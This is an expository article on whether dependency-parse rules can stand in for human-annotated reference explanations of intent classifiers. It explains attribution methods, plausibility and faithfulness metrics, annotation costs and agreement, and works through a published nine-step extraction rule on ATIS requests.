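# Can linguistic rules replace human annotation of reference explanations for text models?

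## Rationales, dependency parses and two meanings of a correct explanation

A text classifier is a program that assigns each piece of text one label from a fixed list. Chatbots use classifiers to work out what a user wants, a task called intent classification. In SNIPS, a public dataset of requests to voice assistants, the request "Book a table at the top-rated pub in Garner" has the label BookRestaurant. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and people can't tell why a request got its label by reading the network's internal numbers. Explanation methods try to identify the words behind a decision. Testing such a method requires a reference answer to compare its output with, which for this request would be the words that explain its label.

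Most readers would name "book" and "table", and some would add "pub". It is less clear whether "Garner" belongs. The chatbot needs the town to make the booking, but a request for a table in any other town would have the same label. Researchers usually settle such questions by having people mark the words, which is slow and expensive. Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Main Predicate and Their Arguments as Explanation Signals For Intent Classification*, instead use a program that picks the main verb and certain words that depend on it grammatically. Whether such rules can replace human annotators depends on what the marked words are used for.

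### Gold and silver

A rationale is the set of words in an input that a person or program has marked as the reason for a label or prediction. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets with human-marked rationales, describes rationales as snippets that support a model's output. In *Teach Me to Explain*, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) review 65 datasets of explanations. They prefer the word "highlights" and mention the objection that "rationale" suggests human-like intent in a program.

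A reference explanation is the rationale against which a researcher scores a model's explanation. It belongs to a gold standard if people marked it instance by instance, and to a silver standard if a program produced it and people checked at most a sample. Silver standards are uncommon. Wiegreffe and Marasović find that people produced the explanations in more than 90% of the datasets they reviewed.

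A reference explanation is sufficient if the marked words alone are enough to reach the label, and comprehensive if it includes all the important words. Wiegreffe and Marasović illustrate the difference with a review whose writer calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and refuses to "waste any more words on it". Either phrase is enough to tell that the review is negative, so an annotator who marks only the first has given a sufficient rationale that is not comprehensive. Typical instructions to annotators encourage short, sufficient rationales and do not require every piece of evidence. A model's explanation can then lose points for including a relevant word that the annotator had no reason to mark.

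### Plausible and faithful explanations

Suppose a method explains the BookRestaurant label by pointing to "table" and "pub". A person may find this explanation convincing even if it is wrong about the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) therefore distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its decision.

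*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier whose explanations were correct in one sense but not the other. It sorted newsgroup messages by whether they were about Christianity or atheism, and it was right on 94% of messages outside its training set. However, its explanations contained words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. An explanation that lists "Posting" looks absurd but correctly reports what the classifier relied on. Listing "church" instead would make the explanation look sensible but hide the fault.

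Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine the reverse case, in which a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. People who use this system will make better decisions because they trust the nicer-looking explanations, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Persuasive but unfaithful explanations could do serious harm in a courtroom. If a judge mistakes one for the model's actual reasoning when it predicts that a defendant will reoffend, the result may be worse than no explanation.

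The phrase "ground truth" blurs this distinction because researchers use it in both senses. DeYoung and colleagues apply it to rationales that people marked, and Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya apply it to the output of their program. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, write that explanations lack a ground truth because having one would require knowing the model's internal reasoning. These positions are compatible, since the phrase can mean either the words that justify a label to a person, which can be collected, or the words that influenced the model, which cannot be identified by reading the text. "Reference explanation" is the safer term because it implies only that researchers score other explanations against it. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that human judgement should play no part in testing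 faithfulness.

### How two attribution methods score words

An attribution method gives each input word a score for its influence on the model's output. Two such methods, integrated gradients and LIME, appear often throughout the literature on reference explanations.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, its embedding. The method begins with a baseline that carries no signal, for text an input whose embeddings are all zero, and moves in a straight line towards the real input. At each step it computes the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each input number. It then averages these gradients and multiplies the average by the distance covered:

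IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here F is the model's output, x the input, x′ the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. A word's score is the sum of the values for all the numbers in its embedding. Using only the gradient at the input would take less computation but can miss a word entirely. For example, the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, so x would score zero despite the rise. Along the path from 0 to 2 the average gradient is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change. The scores always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. In practice the method replaces the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to come within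 5%. When they applied it to a model that sorts questions by the type of answer sought, "how many" scored highly for numeric questions, as one would hope, but the name "charles" scored highly for a yes/no question.

LIME, a method by Ribeiro and colleagues, needs no access to the inside of the model. It makes many copies of the input with randomly chosen words deleted and records the model's probability for the label on each copy. It then fits these records with a linear model in which each word present adds a fixed weight to the prediction. The fit minimises Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where f(z) is the real model's probability for copy z, g(z) is the linear model's estimate, and π(z) is a weight that is larger for copies closer to the original. The word weights are the scores, and a limit on how many can be non-zero keeps the explanation short. Random sampling makes the explanations somewhat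 uncertain, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this uncertainty in detail. If the model is strongly non-linear even around this one input, there may be no linear model that describes it well, however many copies LIME samples.

A poor match with a reference explanation is therefore hard to interpret. The model may have used the wrong words, or it may have used the right words and the attribution method failed to identify them. Sundararajan and colleagues could not find an empirical test that reliably distinguished these two failures. When the reference comes from a rule, the rule may also be wrong.

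### Four measures on one example

DeYoung and colleagues proposed the measures that most later work uses. We can compute four of them for an invented request, "Cancel my dinner reservation for tonight", with the label CancelBooking. In this example, the reference explanation is "cancel", "dinner" and "reservation", and the three words with the highest attribution scores are "cancel", "reservation" and "tonight".

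Token F1 compares the two lists word by word. Precision P is the share of the explanation's words that are in the reference, and recall R is the share of the reference words that are in the explanation.

Token F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The explanation and the reference have three words each and share two of them, so precision, recall and Token F1 are all 2/3, or about 0.67.

IOU F1 compares spans, meaning unbroken runs of words. The letters stand for intersection over union:

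IOU(A, B) = (number of words in both A and B) / (number of words in A or B)

Two spans match only if this value is above 0.5, and the F1 formula then applies to matched spans instead of words. Suppose the reference has two spans, "cancel" and "dinner reservation", and the explanation has three, "cancel", "reservation" and "tonight". "Cancel" matches. "Reservation" does not, because it covers one word of a two-word span, which gives exactly 0.5, and on short texts one word can decide the result. With one match, precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and IOU F1 is 0.40. If a researcher treated all the marked words as a single set, the score would be zero, because two of the four distinct words are shared, which is again exactly 0.5.

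The two scores can rank models differently. On the film reviews in ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues compared versions of one model trained with and without human rationales. The version trained without them had a higher Token F1 (0.322 against 0.285) but a much lower IOU F1 (0.012 against 0.124).

The sufficiency and comprehensiveness metrics measure how the model's prediction changes when words are removed from the text. Let m(x) be the model's probability for the predicted label given the full text x, and let r be the words in the explanation.

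Sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

Suppose the model gives CancelBooking a probability of 0.90 on the full request, 0.85 on the explanation's words alone, "cancel reservation tonight", and 0.30 on the remaining words, "my dinner for". Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, and a low value is good because the explanation's words nearly preserve the prediction. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, and a high value is good because the probability falls sharply without those words. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) instead measures sufficiency by how often the predicted label stays the same when only the top words are kept, so a higher score is better.

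Sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which are meant to measure faithfulness, were calculated without the reference explanation. Using annotators or rules to produce that explanation can therefore affect Token F1 and IOU F1, which measure plausibility, but not these two metrics. Their weakness is that a model's confidence may drop simply because an input such as "my dinner for" is unlike what people say to a chatbot. Sundararajan and colleagues raise a similar concern about altered images.

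Plausibility and faithfulness scores can also rank explanation methods differently in practice. On the film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues used the same trained model to compare LIME with attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to the network's internal summary of the text. They measured agreement with human marks by the area under the precision-recall curve, which suits graded scores because it needs no cut-off. Attention did better on this measure, with 0.417 against 0.280 for LIME, but LIME did better on comprehensiveness, with 0.187 against 0.129.

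Token F1 does need a cut-off, and the choice can limit the score. Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya take the five highest-scoring words, but their reference explanations average 3.4 words on SNIPS and 4.2 on ATIS, a dataset of airline enquiries. Against a three-word reference, a five-word explanation can reach a Token F1 of at most 0.75, because its precision is only 0.6 even when it contains all three words.

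### What a dependency parse contains

Many of the rules that might replace annotators use a dependency parse, a tree that links each word of a sentence to the word it depends on and names the relation. The relation names below come from Universal Dependencies, which annotates many languages under one scheme. TurkuNLP's *Universal Dependencies* guide lists 37 relations. The example sentence is "I want to book a dinner table at the pub in Garner".

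| Word | Depends on | Relation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| want | nothing | root | the top of the tree |
| I | want | nsubj | subject |
| book | want | xcomp | open clausal complement: a further predicate with no subject of its own |
| table | book | obj | direct object |
| dinner | table | compound | a noun that forms a unit with another noun |
| pub | book | obl | oblique nominal: a noun attached to a predicate, in English usually by a preposition |
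| Garner | pub | nmod | noun modifier: a noun attached to another noun |

The small words ("to", "a", "at", "the", "in") each depend on the word they introduce. The word at the root is the main predicate, and the words or phrases that fill its roles, such as its subject or object, are its arguments. In this sentence the main predicate, "want", is little help in identifying the user's intent because it could begin almost any request. The informative verb is its open clausal complement, "book". The labels *obl* and *nmod* differ in what the noun attaches to. In the *obl* entry of Universal Dependencies, "daisies" is an oblique nominal in "we prefer lilies to daisies" because it depends on the verb "prefer", while "lilies" is a noun modifier in "a preference for lilies" because it depends on the noun "preference".

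The main predicate is usually, but not always, a verb. Universal Dependencies' *UD English Atis* is a treebank (a collection of parsed sentences) of hand-parsed ATIS enquiries. According to Universal Dependencies' *Treebank Statistics*, the root is a verb in 68% of its 5,432 sentences and a noun in 11%. For example, "flights from Pittsburgh to Baltimore" has no verb, and its root is "flights".

With thousands of new requests, the trees come from a parser, a program that has usually learned from treebanks, and it makes mistakes. In the example, "at the pub" could also attach to "table", describing which table the speaker wants. The meaning hardly changes, but "pub" would then be a noun modifier, and a rule that collects the oblique nominals of "book" would miss it. Compounds are another source of errors. According to an archived Universal Dependencies note on *compound*, Stanford's automatic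 converter, which turns older treebanks into this format, could attach every noun in a phrase to the last one. In "oil price futures", "oil" would then depend on "futures" when it should depend on "price". Spoken requests also contain false starts and transcription errors. *Dependency Parsing for Spoken Dialog Systems* (2019) describes a parser trained partly on transcripts of people talking to a dialog system, which suggests that existing treebanks alone did not cover such language well enough.

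### Replacing annotators for which purpose?

Wiegreffe and Marasović list three reasons researchers collect human explanations: to give a model extra guidance in training, to train models that explain their own predictions, and to evaluate the plausibility of explanations. A rule could be good enough for one purpose and useless for another.

If a rule will be used to score explanations, the obvious test is to have people mark a sample of the same texts and compare their marks with the rule's. Most uses don't require perfect overlap. A researcher who only wants to know which of two models gives more plausible explanations just needs the rule and the annotators to rank the models in the same order. A weaker test is to show people only the words that the rule marked and ask them to guess the label. If they guess correctly, the marked words are sufficient to identify the label, but people might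 not have chosen those words themselves.

Rule-made labels can contain more errors when they are used for training. Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya use theirs to steer models towards certain words, and even labels with many mistakes might help if they improve the model's predictions on new requests. A higher Token F1 against the same rule is much weaker evidence that the labels help, since the model has been trained to agree with that rule.

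Researchers also use reference explanations to study models, for instance to find out whether a network has learned a rule of grammar. For this purpose, what people would mark matters less than whether there is independent reason, such as the grammar of the sentence, to think that a model must have used the marked word to get the answer right.

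## What human rationale annotation costs and how much annotators agree

A linguistic rule is worth using only if it saves enough work to make up for its mistakes. That depends on how long people take to mark rationales and how closely they agree.

### Time and money

In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) timed 178 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Three workers annotated each of 200 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of short extracts from film reviews. The task had three versions.

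| Task | Average time per sentence | Pay per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the label (positive or negative) | 141 seconds | $0.25 |
| Mark the rationale, with the label given | 110 seconds | $0.30 |
| Choose the label and mark the rationale | 263 seconds | $0.35 |

Annotating labels and rationales together took slightly longer than doing the two tasks separately, so combining them saves no time. For a dataset that already has labels, the relevant figure is the 110 seconds spent on rationales alone.

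Suppose a researcher wants three people to mark each of 21,000 chatbot requests that already have labels:

21,000 × 3 × 110.3 seconds ≈ 1,930 hours

This comes to about $31,000 at $16 an hour, the minimum that Joshi and colleagues report paying. Screening costs extra. They paid $0.50 per sentence for a qualifying task, which they used to select 250 workers.

Chatbot requests would probably cost less to annotate because they are shorter. SST sentences average 19 words, while the request "Book a table at the top-rated pub in Garner" has nine. If annotation time were proportional to length, a nine-word request would take about 51 seconds, and the whole set would take about 900 hours and cost about $14,400. The actual saving would be smaller, since workers have to read the label and decide what counts as a reason no matter how short the text is.

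The 110-second figure is uncertain, because $0.30 for 110 seconds of work is less than $10 an hour, which does not fit a minimum of $16. Joshi and colleagues may have topped up the pay, or the figure may be the combined time of the three workers on a sentence. If the time is combined, each worker took about 37 seconds, and the estimate for 21,000 requests of SST length falls to about 640 hours and $10,300. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, expected a similar task to take about 40 seconds. Even the lower estimate is a large sum for a small research group, while a parser can process the same requests for almost nothing.

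Some purposes require rationales for only part of a dataset. Joshi and colleagues also trained a model on 1,000 labelled sentences and compared ways of using additional annotation time. On reviews from other sources, 30 minutes of marking rationales (about 16 sentences) and 24 hours of labelling new sentences gave similar accuracy. When more time was available, labelling was the better use of it. These results are averages over three training runs, so the benefit from only 16 sentences needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

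### Careless workers and vague instructions

After Joshi and colleagues discarded low-effort answers, workers agreed fairly well about film reviews. Fleiss' kappa for their labels was 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Their rationales overlapped at a rate of 0.78 when they saw the correct label, and 0.66 when they also had to choose the label.

Without such filtering, the results can be very poor. Chiang and Lee had Mechanical Turk workers mark words in 100 sentences from SST-2, the version of SST with only positive and negative labels, and 100 questions from CoS-E, a set of multiple-choice commonsense questions. They picked items with an obvious answer and told the workers what it was. About 17% of the CoS-E annotations from workers with an approval rate (the share of past tasks that employers accepted) above 80% had no marked words, although the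 instructions warned against this. Among workers with a rate above 95%, only about 1.7% handed in such blanks. Other workers marked only the first word of each text, or mostly punctuation and stop words (very common words such as "the" and "is"). Some workers with Amazon's "Master" qualification also did consistently poor work.

Chiang and Lee therefore selected good workers by hand before testing different instructions. When asked to label each word that supports the reviewer's sentiment, these workers marked 36% of the words in an average sentence, and 21% of the marked words were stop words. Replacing "support" with "critical for predicting", or "word" with "parts", had no consistent effect.

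Examples had a clearer effect. Workers who saw four sample annotations with complete phrases marked longer stretches of text, and more stop words, than workers whose samples showed only the most telling words. Workers produced the shortest rationales when told to mark a word if removing it would reduce their confidence in the answer. This precise instruction also improved agreement on some of the data, but examples did not.

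The length of a reference explanation is thus partly the researcher's choice. A rule that picks a verb and its object will score better against short rationales than against complete phrases. Chiang and Lee found that some attribution methods also scored better against rationales that annotators produced under particular instructions.

### Age, ethnicity and individual differences

Careful people with the same instructions still mark different words. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) analysed annotations from 744 people in six groups, defined by age (below 36 or above 37) and ethnicity (Black, Latino or White). The texts came from SST-2, CoS-E and DynaSent, a sentiment dataset of customer reviews. One person from each group annotated each text. Annotators chose their own labels, and the comparison of rationales covers only the texts that all six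 people labelled the same way.

| Dataset | Texts compared | Token F1 between pairs of groups | Average share of words marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaSent | 209 | 0.60–0.67 | 31.9% |
| SST-2 | 152 | 0.52–0.64 | 29.6% |
| CoS-E | 161 | 0.41–0.52 | 33.0% |

One CoS-E question asks where you would find people standing in a line outside, and the answer is "bus depot". Jakobsen and colleagues point out that one person might give "people standing" as the reason and another "a line outside". Both reasons are sensible but share no words.

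The differences between groups were small. When Jakobsen and colleagues compared each group's rationales with randomly chosen ones from the other five, the average Token F1 ranged from 0.54 for young Black annotators to 0.58 for White annotators. Each group supplied one annotation per text, so these data do not show how well two members of the same group would agree. Much of the disagreement may come from differences between individuals rather than between groups.

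The choice of annotators can still affect how models score. Jakobsen and colleagues extracted explanations from 16 models and found that, on the sentiment datasets, they mostly matched older annotators better than younger ones. With one of their two attribution methods, the gap between the best-matched and worst-matched groups averaged 0.054 in Token F1, and the average score was 0.29. The models' explanations therefore differed much more from people's marks than people's marks differed from each other.

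### When annotators also dispute the label

Hate speech is harder to annotate because people often disagree about the label itself. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement for two datasets using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does. HateXplain contains 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab, and three annotators labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. Agreement was 0.42 for labels and 0.49 for rationales. In HateBRXplain, two experts labelled 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians as offensive or not offensive. Agreement was 0.75 for labels and 0.62 for rationales. Expertise may explain the higher figures, but the experts also had one fewer label to choose from.

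The average IOU between annotators' rationales was 0.35 in HateXplain and 0.67 in HateBRXplain. IOU F1 counts two rationales as a match only if their overlap is more than 0.5, so many pairs of HateXplain annotators would not match.

One HateXplain post insults people who support immigration. All three annotators marked "immigration", "islamic", "progressives" and "globalists". Annotators 1 and 3, who labelled the post hate speech, also marked "illegal". Only annotator 2, who labelled it offensive, marked "culture", "refugees" and "idiot". Annotators 1 and 2 both marked "liberal". These marks give a token F1 of 0.91 between annotators 1 and 3, 0.71 between 1 and 2, and 0.62 between 2 and 3.

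Researchers commonly combine such marks by majority vote. In this example, the vote keeps the six words that at least two people marked, which are exactly the words annotator 1 marked. It drops "idiot", arguably the best evidence for calling the post offensive. Muscato and colleagues also tested references that keep every word and weight it by the share of annotators who marked it.

Annotators also disagree when they rate finished explanations. Muscato and colleagues asked five people to rate a model's explanations for 40 posts on a scale from 1 to 5, and found low agreement. For a post about girls joining the Boy Scouts, the five plausibility ratings were 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1.

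### Are human rationales enough for a model?

Even if annotators agreed perfectly, a model might not predict the right label from the words they marked alone. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) applied the sufficiency and comprehensiveness metrics to human rationales from six datasets. They used four kinds of model, from logistic regression to RoBERTa, a pretrained neural network. They reversed the sufficiency scale, so that 1 is the best score.

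Human rationales often scored poorly. With RoBERTa, the most accurate model, comprehensiveness was only about 0.3 to 0.5. On five of the six datasets, human rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or random forests, which are simpler and less accurate. Because scores vary with the model, a low score does not by itself show that the annotators chose badly.

In some cases the annotators had missed something. One Wikipedia comment contained two insults, but the rationale included only one, and deleting that one barely changed the prediction. In other cases the problem was in the model. An annotator marked "sits" and "laying" in a pair of sentences, one saying that a man sits on a couch and the other that he is lying on it. Those words contain the contradiction, but the model could not detect it from them alone.

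The metric can also mislead. Annotators marked nothing in comments without a personal attack, and the model predicted "no attack" for an empty text, so an empty rationale appeared to be perfectly sufficient. Carton and colleagues correct for this by comparing the sufficiency S of a rationale with that of an empty text:

Normalised sufficiency = (S(rationale) − S(empty)) / (1 − S(empty))

For example, suppose a model gives the predicted label a probability of 0.90 for the full text, 0.85 for the rationale and 0.80 for an empty text. S is then 0.95 for the rationale, but the empty text already scores 0.90. Normalised sufficiency is 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.5, because, compared with the empty text, the rationale raises the probability only half as much as the full text does.

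A model's confidence and its accuracy can also change in different directions. On MultiRC, a set of reading comprehension questions, human rationales had a sufficiency of 0.85, yet RoBERTa's accuracy rose when it was given only those rationales. On SST, sufficiency was almost the same but accuracy fell, though Carton and colleagues had derived those rationales from people's ratings of phrases.

They also deleted words from the rationales at random to see how quickly the scores fell. Rationales for film reviews and personal attacks were highly redundant, with several pieces of evidence that each supported the label. In tasks that compare a question or claim with a document, the marked words tended to depend more on one another. Where the evidence is redundant, a rule can lose points on Token F1 for marking different but equally good words.

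### Which kinds of words people mark

A rule that uses grammar will favour certain kinds of words. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2024) examined which kinds people and attribution methods favour, using e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which annotators marked the words that show whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The annotators most often marked nouns, verbs, adjectives, adpositions (in English mainly prepositions) and determiners such as "the".

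People marked about four words per pair on average, so Kamp and colleagues took the four highest-scoring words from each of six attribution methods. The methods fell into two groups:

- Integrated gradients and two related methods that multiply gradients by the input. About 10% of their top words were punctuation marks, and about 40% of those from integrated gradients were stop words.
- LIME, the plain gradient and Partition SHAP, which like LIME changes the input and observes the effect. Their preferences were closer to those of people.

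Kamp and colleagues compared the three methods in the integrated gradients group with the other three methods and with people, separately for stop words, punctuation and parts of speech. The differences were statistically significant in 25 of the 36 comparisons, and no differences within either group were significant.

Punctuation is unlikely to be evidence in this task, since both sentences in a pair normally end with a full stop. Kamp and colleagues suggest that some methods locate the right part of the sentence but not the exact word. This would fit their finding that methods differ less when compared on phrases instead of single words.

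LIME would probably also score higher than integrated gradients against a rule that picks verbs and nouns. If the rule and human annotators rank these methods in the same order, that may only be because both tend to pick content words, so the agreement would not show that the rule picks the right verbs and nouns.

### What agreement with people can prove

Disagreement among annotators limits how well any substitute can score, because no single set of words can fully match two annotators who marked different ones. But that limit can be higher than the score annotators reach against each other. In the immigration example, annotators 2 and 3 scored only 0.62 against each other, while annotator 1's words scored 0.71 and 0.91 against theirs. A rule that picks the words most people agree on could match the average annotator better than another annotator would.

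However, a substitute can match people's level of agreement and still be useless. A rule that marks every word has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, the share of words that the annotator marked, so its Token F1 is 2p / (1 + p). With the average shares that Jakobsen and colleagues report, this gives about 0.48 on DynaSent and 0.46 on SST-2, well below the agreement between people. On CoS-E it gives about 0.50, near the top of the human range of 0.41 to 0.52. Anyone who compares a rule with annotators should therefore also report the score of a trivial rule like this one, or use a measure that corrects for chance.

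Rules and people also make different kinds of mistakes. If one of three annotators overlooks a word, a majority vote still includes it as long as the other two mark it. A rule repeats its mistake in every sentence with the same structure, and running it again does not correct the mistake. For example, a rule might miss the place name in every restaurant booking and still agree with people as well as they agree with each other, but it would be no use to a researcher who wants to know whether a model relies on place names.

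## A dependency rule for chatbot requests: how it works and where parsing breaks it

A rule's repeated mistakes are easier to find when the rule is simple enough to apply by hand. Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya published their rule as nine steps and applied it to about 21,000 requests from the ATIS and SNIPS datasets. ATIS has 21 intents, all related to air travel, and some are hard to tell apart. SNIPS has seven intents from separate domains, such as restaurants, films and music.

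### Why slots do not explain an intent

Both datasets already mark the slots in each request, which are the details the chatbot needs in order to act, such as a city or the name of a playlist. Reusing slots as reference explanations would require no new annotation, but they usually cover the wrong words. In "which airlines fly from Boston to Washington DC via other cities", the slots are "Boston", "Washington" and "DC". The label is atis-airline, but none of the slots shows that the user is asking about airlines. The word "airlines" is important because ATIS has separate intents for aircraft and flights. In the SNIPS request "Add artist to playlist Epic Gaming", the slots are "artist", "Epic" and "Gaming", which leaves out "add" and "playlist".

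Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya use a substitution test to reject slots and adjectives. Naming other cities or another playlist would not change the intent of a request. Changing "cheapest" to "costliest" in "Please list all cheapest flights on United from Denver to Baltimore" does not change it either.

The test is reasonable, but the rule is not always consistent with it. Changing "list" to "show" in the same request would not affect the intent either, yet the rule keeps "list". Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya acknowledge that slots hint at the intent in some requests, and suggest that identifying those cases could improve the explanations.

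### The nine steps

The steps, slightly reworded, are:

1. Parse the request. (Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya used Stanford CoreNLP, a toolkit for analysing text.)
2. Find the main predicate.
3. Go down the tree from the root.
4. Collect the words that depend on the main predicate as its direct object, subject, open clausal complement or oblique nominal.
5. If the main predicate has several oblique nominals, take the one that is a common noun.
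6. Mark the collected words.
7. Look at the words that depend on the collected words, and mark any that are compounds but not proper nouns.
8. Put all the words visited in this way into the explanation, along with the main predicate.
9. Delete stop words, using the list in NLTK, a Python library for language processing.

The main predicate usually names the action, such as "set" or "delete" in requests about alarms. The direct object usually names the domain. "Set up an alarm for 9 AM tomorrow" and "Set up a meeting for 9 AM tomorrow" differ only in their objects but have different intents. Step 2 looks for a main predicate instead of a main verb because some requests, such as "Ground Transportation at Baltimore airport", have no verb.

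The other relations cover requests where the verb and its object are not enough. In "I need to fly from Atlanta to Denver", the main predicate is only "need", and the open clausal complement "fly" supplies the topic. Oblique nominals distinguish "Add this item to the grocery" from "Add this item to a playlist", which have the same verb and object. Subjects matter in questions such as "which airlines fly", where the topic comes before the verb. Compounds complete a noun, so the rule marks "television show" rather than just "show".

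The rule leaves out adjectives and nominal modifiers because Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya regard them as details of the request rather than signs of its intent. In air travel enquiries, this mostly removes place names. The English ATIS treebank has 8,573 nominal modifiers, according to Universal Dependencies, and 84% of them are proper nouns attached to a common noun, as in "flights from Pittsburgh".

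The rule is unclear in two cases. The first is a request with a single place name attached to the verb. Step 5 applies only when there are several oblique nominals, so the steps would keep the name, but Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya also write that they eliminate oblique nominals that are proper nouns, which would remove it. The second is a compound attached to the main predicate. In "Ground Transportation at Baltimore airport", "ground" depends directly on the root, "transportation". Step 7 covers only the dependents of words collected in step 4, so the rule, read literally, drops "ground".

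None of the nine steps uses the label, so the rule also works on requests that nobody has labelled yet. However, it marks the same words whatever the label is, and it does not distinguish words that support the label from words that point to a different one. For example, "how many" would be the obvious evidence for the ATIS intent atis-quantity, but the rule drops "how" as a stop word and "many" as an adjective.

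### Running the rule by hand

Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya show why the choice of words matters with two requests that both mention airlines and meals. "Find me an airline with a meal facility" is about airlines, while "What are my meal options on airlines from Boston to Denver" is about meals. A model that relies on frequent words tends to label the second request atis-airline, which is far more common in the training data than atis-meal.

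Applying the published steps to correct parses gives these outputs for the pair and three other ATIS requests:

| Request | Label | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Find me an airline with a meal facility | atis-airline | find, airline |
| What are my meal options on airlines from Boston to Denver | atis-meal | meal, options |
| which airlines fly from Boston to Washington DC via other cities | atis-airline | airlines, fly, cities |
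| At the Charlotte airport, how many different types of aircraft are there for us | atis-aircraft | airport, types |
| show me all the Lufthansa flights between Philadelphia and Denver | atis-flight | show, flights |

The rule handles the first two requests well. In the first, "find" is the main predicate and "airline" is its direct object. "Facility" is a nominal modifier of "airline", so the rule drops it and never reaches "meal", which depends on "facility". In the second, the usual analysis makes "what" the root and "options" its subject. The rule keeps "meal", a compound of "options", and drops "airlines", a nominal modifier. Step 9 then deletes "what". If a parser made "options" the root instead, "meal" would be in the same position as "ground" in the earlier example, and following the steps literally would drop "meal", the most important word.

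In the third request, "cities" is the only common noun among the oblique nominals, so step 5 keeps it. The word adds little here and could mislead, because ATIS also has an intent called atis-city.

The rule fails on the aircraft request even when the parse is correct. The root is "are", its subject is "types", and its oblique nominals are "airport" and "us". Step 5 keeps "airport" because it is a common noun. "Charlotte" is a compound but also a proper noun, so step 7 excludes it. "Aircraft" is a nominal modifier of "types", and no step collects nominal modifiers. Step 9 then deletes "are", which leaves "airport types" as the explanation.

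Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya write that the explanation of this request must include "aircraft". They also report that BERT, one of the neural networks they trained, gets the label wrong because it relies on "airport". The rule appears to choose "airport" too, the same mistake it is supposed to correct in the model. This follows from applying the published steps to a basic parse, in which each word depends on only one other. Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya do not report this output, and their program may behave differently. They say that training on the rule's explanations helped BERT with this request, which would be surprising if those explanations pointed to "airport" whenever a request had this structure.

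The pattern is fairly common. According to Universal Dependencies, the English ATIS treebank has 861 common nouns that modify another common noun in this way. They occur in at most 16% of its sentences, since a sentence can have several. Many are probably harmless details, such as "morning" in "flights in the morning".

Keeping every common noun of this kind would restore "aircraft", but it would also add "airlines" to the explanation of the request about meals. A narrower fix would be to make a short list of nouns that carry little meaning on their own, such as "types" and "kinds", and add a tenth step that follows the tree one link further when it reaches a noun on the list.

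Polite phrasing such as "I want to" causes another problem. From "book a dinner table at the pub in Garner", the rule extracts "book", "dinner", "table" and "pub". Adding "I want to", as in the earlier example, moves "table" and "pub" one level down the tree, where step 7 accepts only compounds, so the output shrinks to "want book". For "I want to know the fare to Denver", the output would be "want know", which doesn't show the intent. "Need" and "want" are among the first finite verbs that Universal Dependencies lists for ATIS, although the rule works well when an object follows them directly, as in "I need a flight".

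### The published steps and the published outputs

Some of the outputs that Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya print fit the steps exactly. For "Where can I watch the television show The Private Affairs of Bel Ami?" they give "watch television show". Their output for the Lufthansa request, "show Lufthansa flights", does not fit, because "Lufthansa" is a compound and a proper noun and step 7 should exclude it. The extra word led two of the three people who saw only this explanation to choose atis-airline instead of atis-flight.

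A tagging error could explain it. Step 7 can exclude a proper noun only if a program has tagged it as one, and capital letters are a useful clue. The ATIS treebank is in lower case, and if the parser also received "lufthansa" in lower case, it may have tagged the name as a common noun.

The explanations also differ in length from what the steps produce. When followed by hand, the steps mark at most three words in each of the ten ATIS requests that Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya quote, while the explanations in their ATIS data average 4.2 words. Ten examples are not a representative sample, but the difference suggests that their program keeps more words than the steps allow, because of tagging errors, parsing errors or details they did not describe. Anyone using the dataset should therefore inspect its explanations rather than rely on the description.

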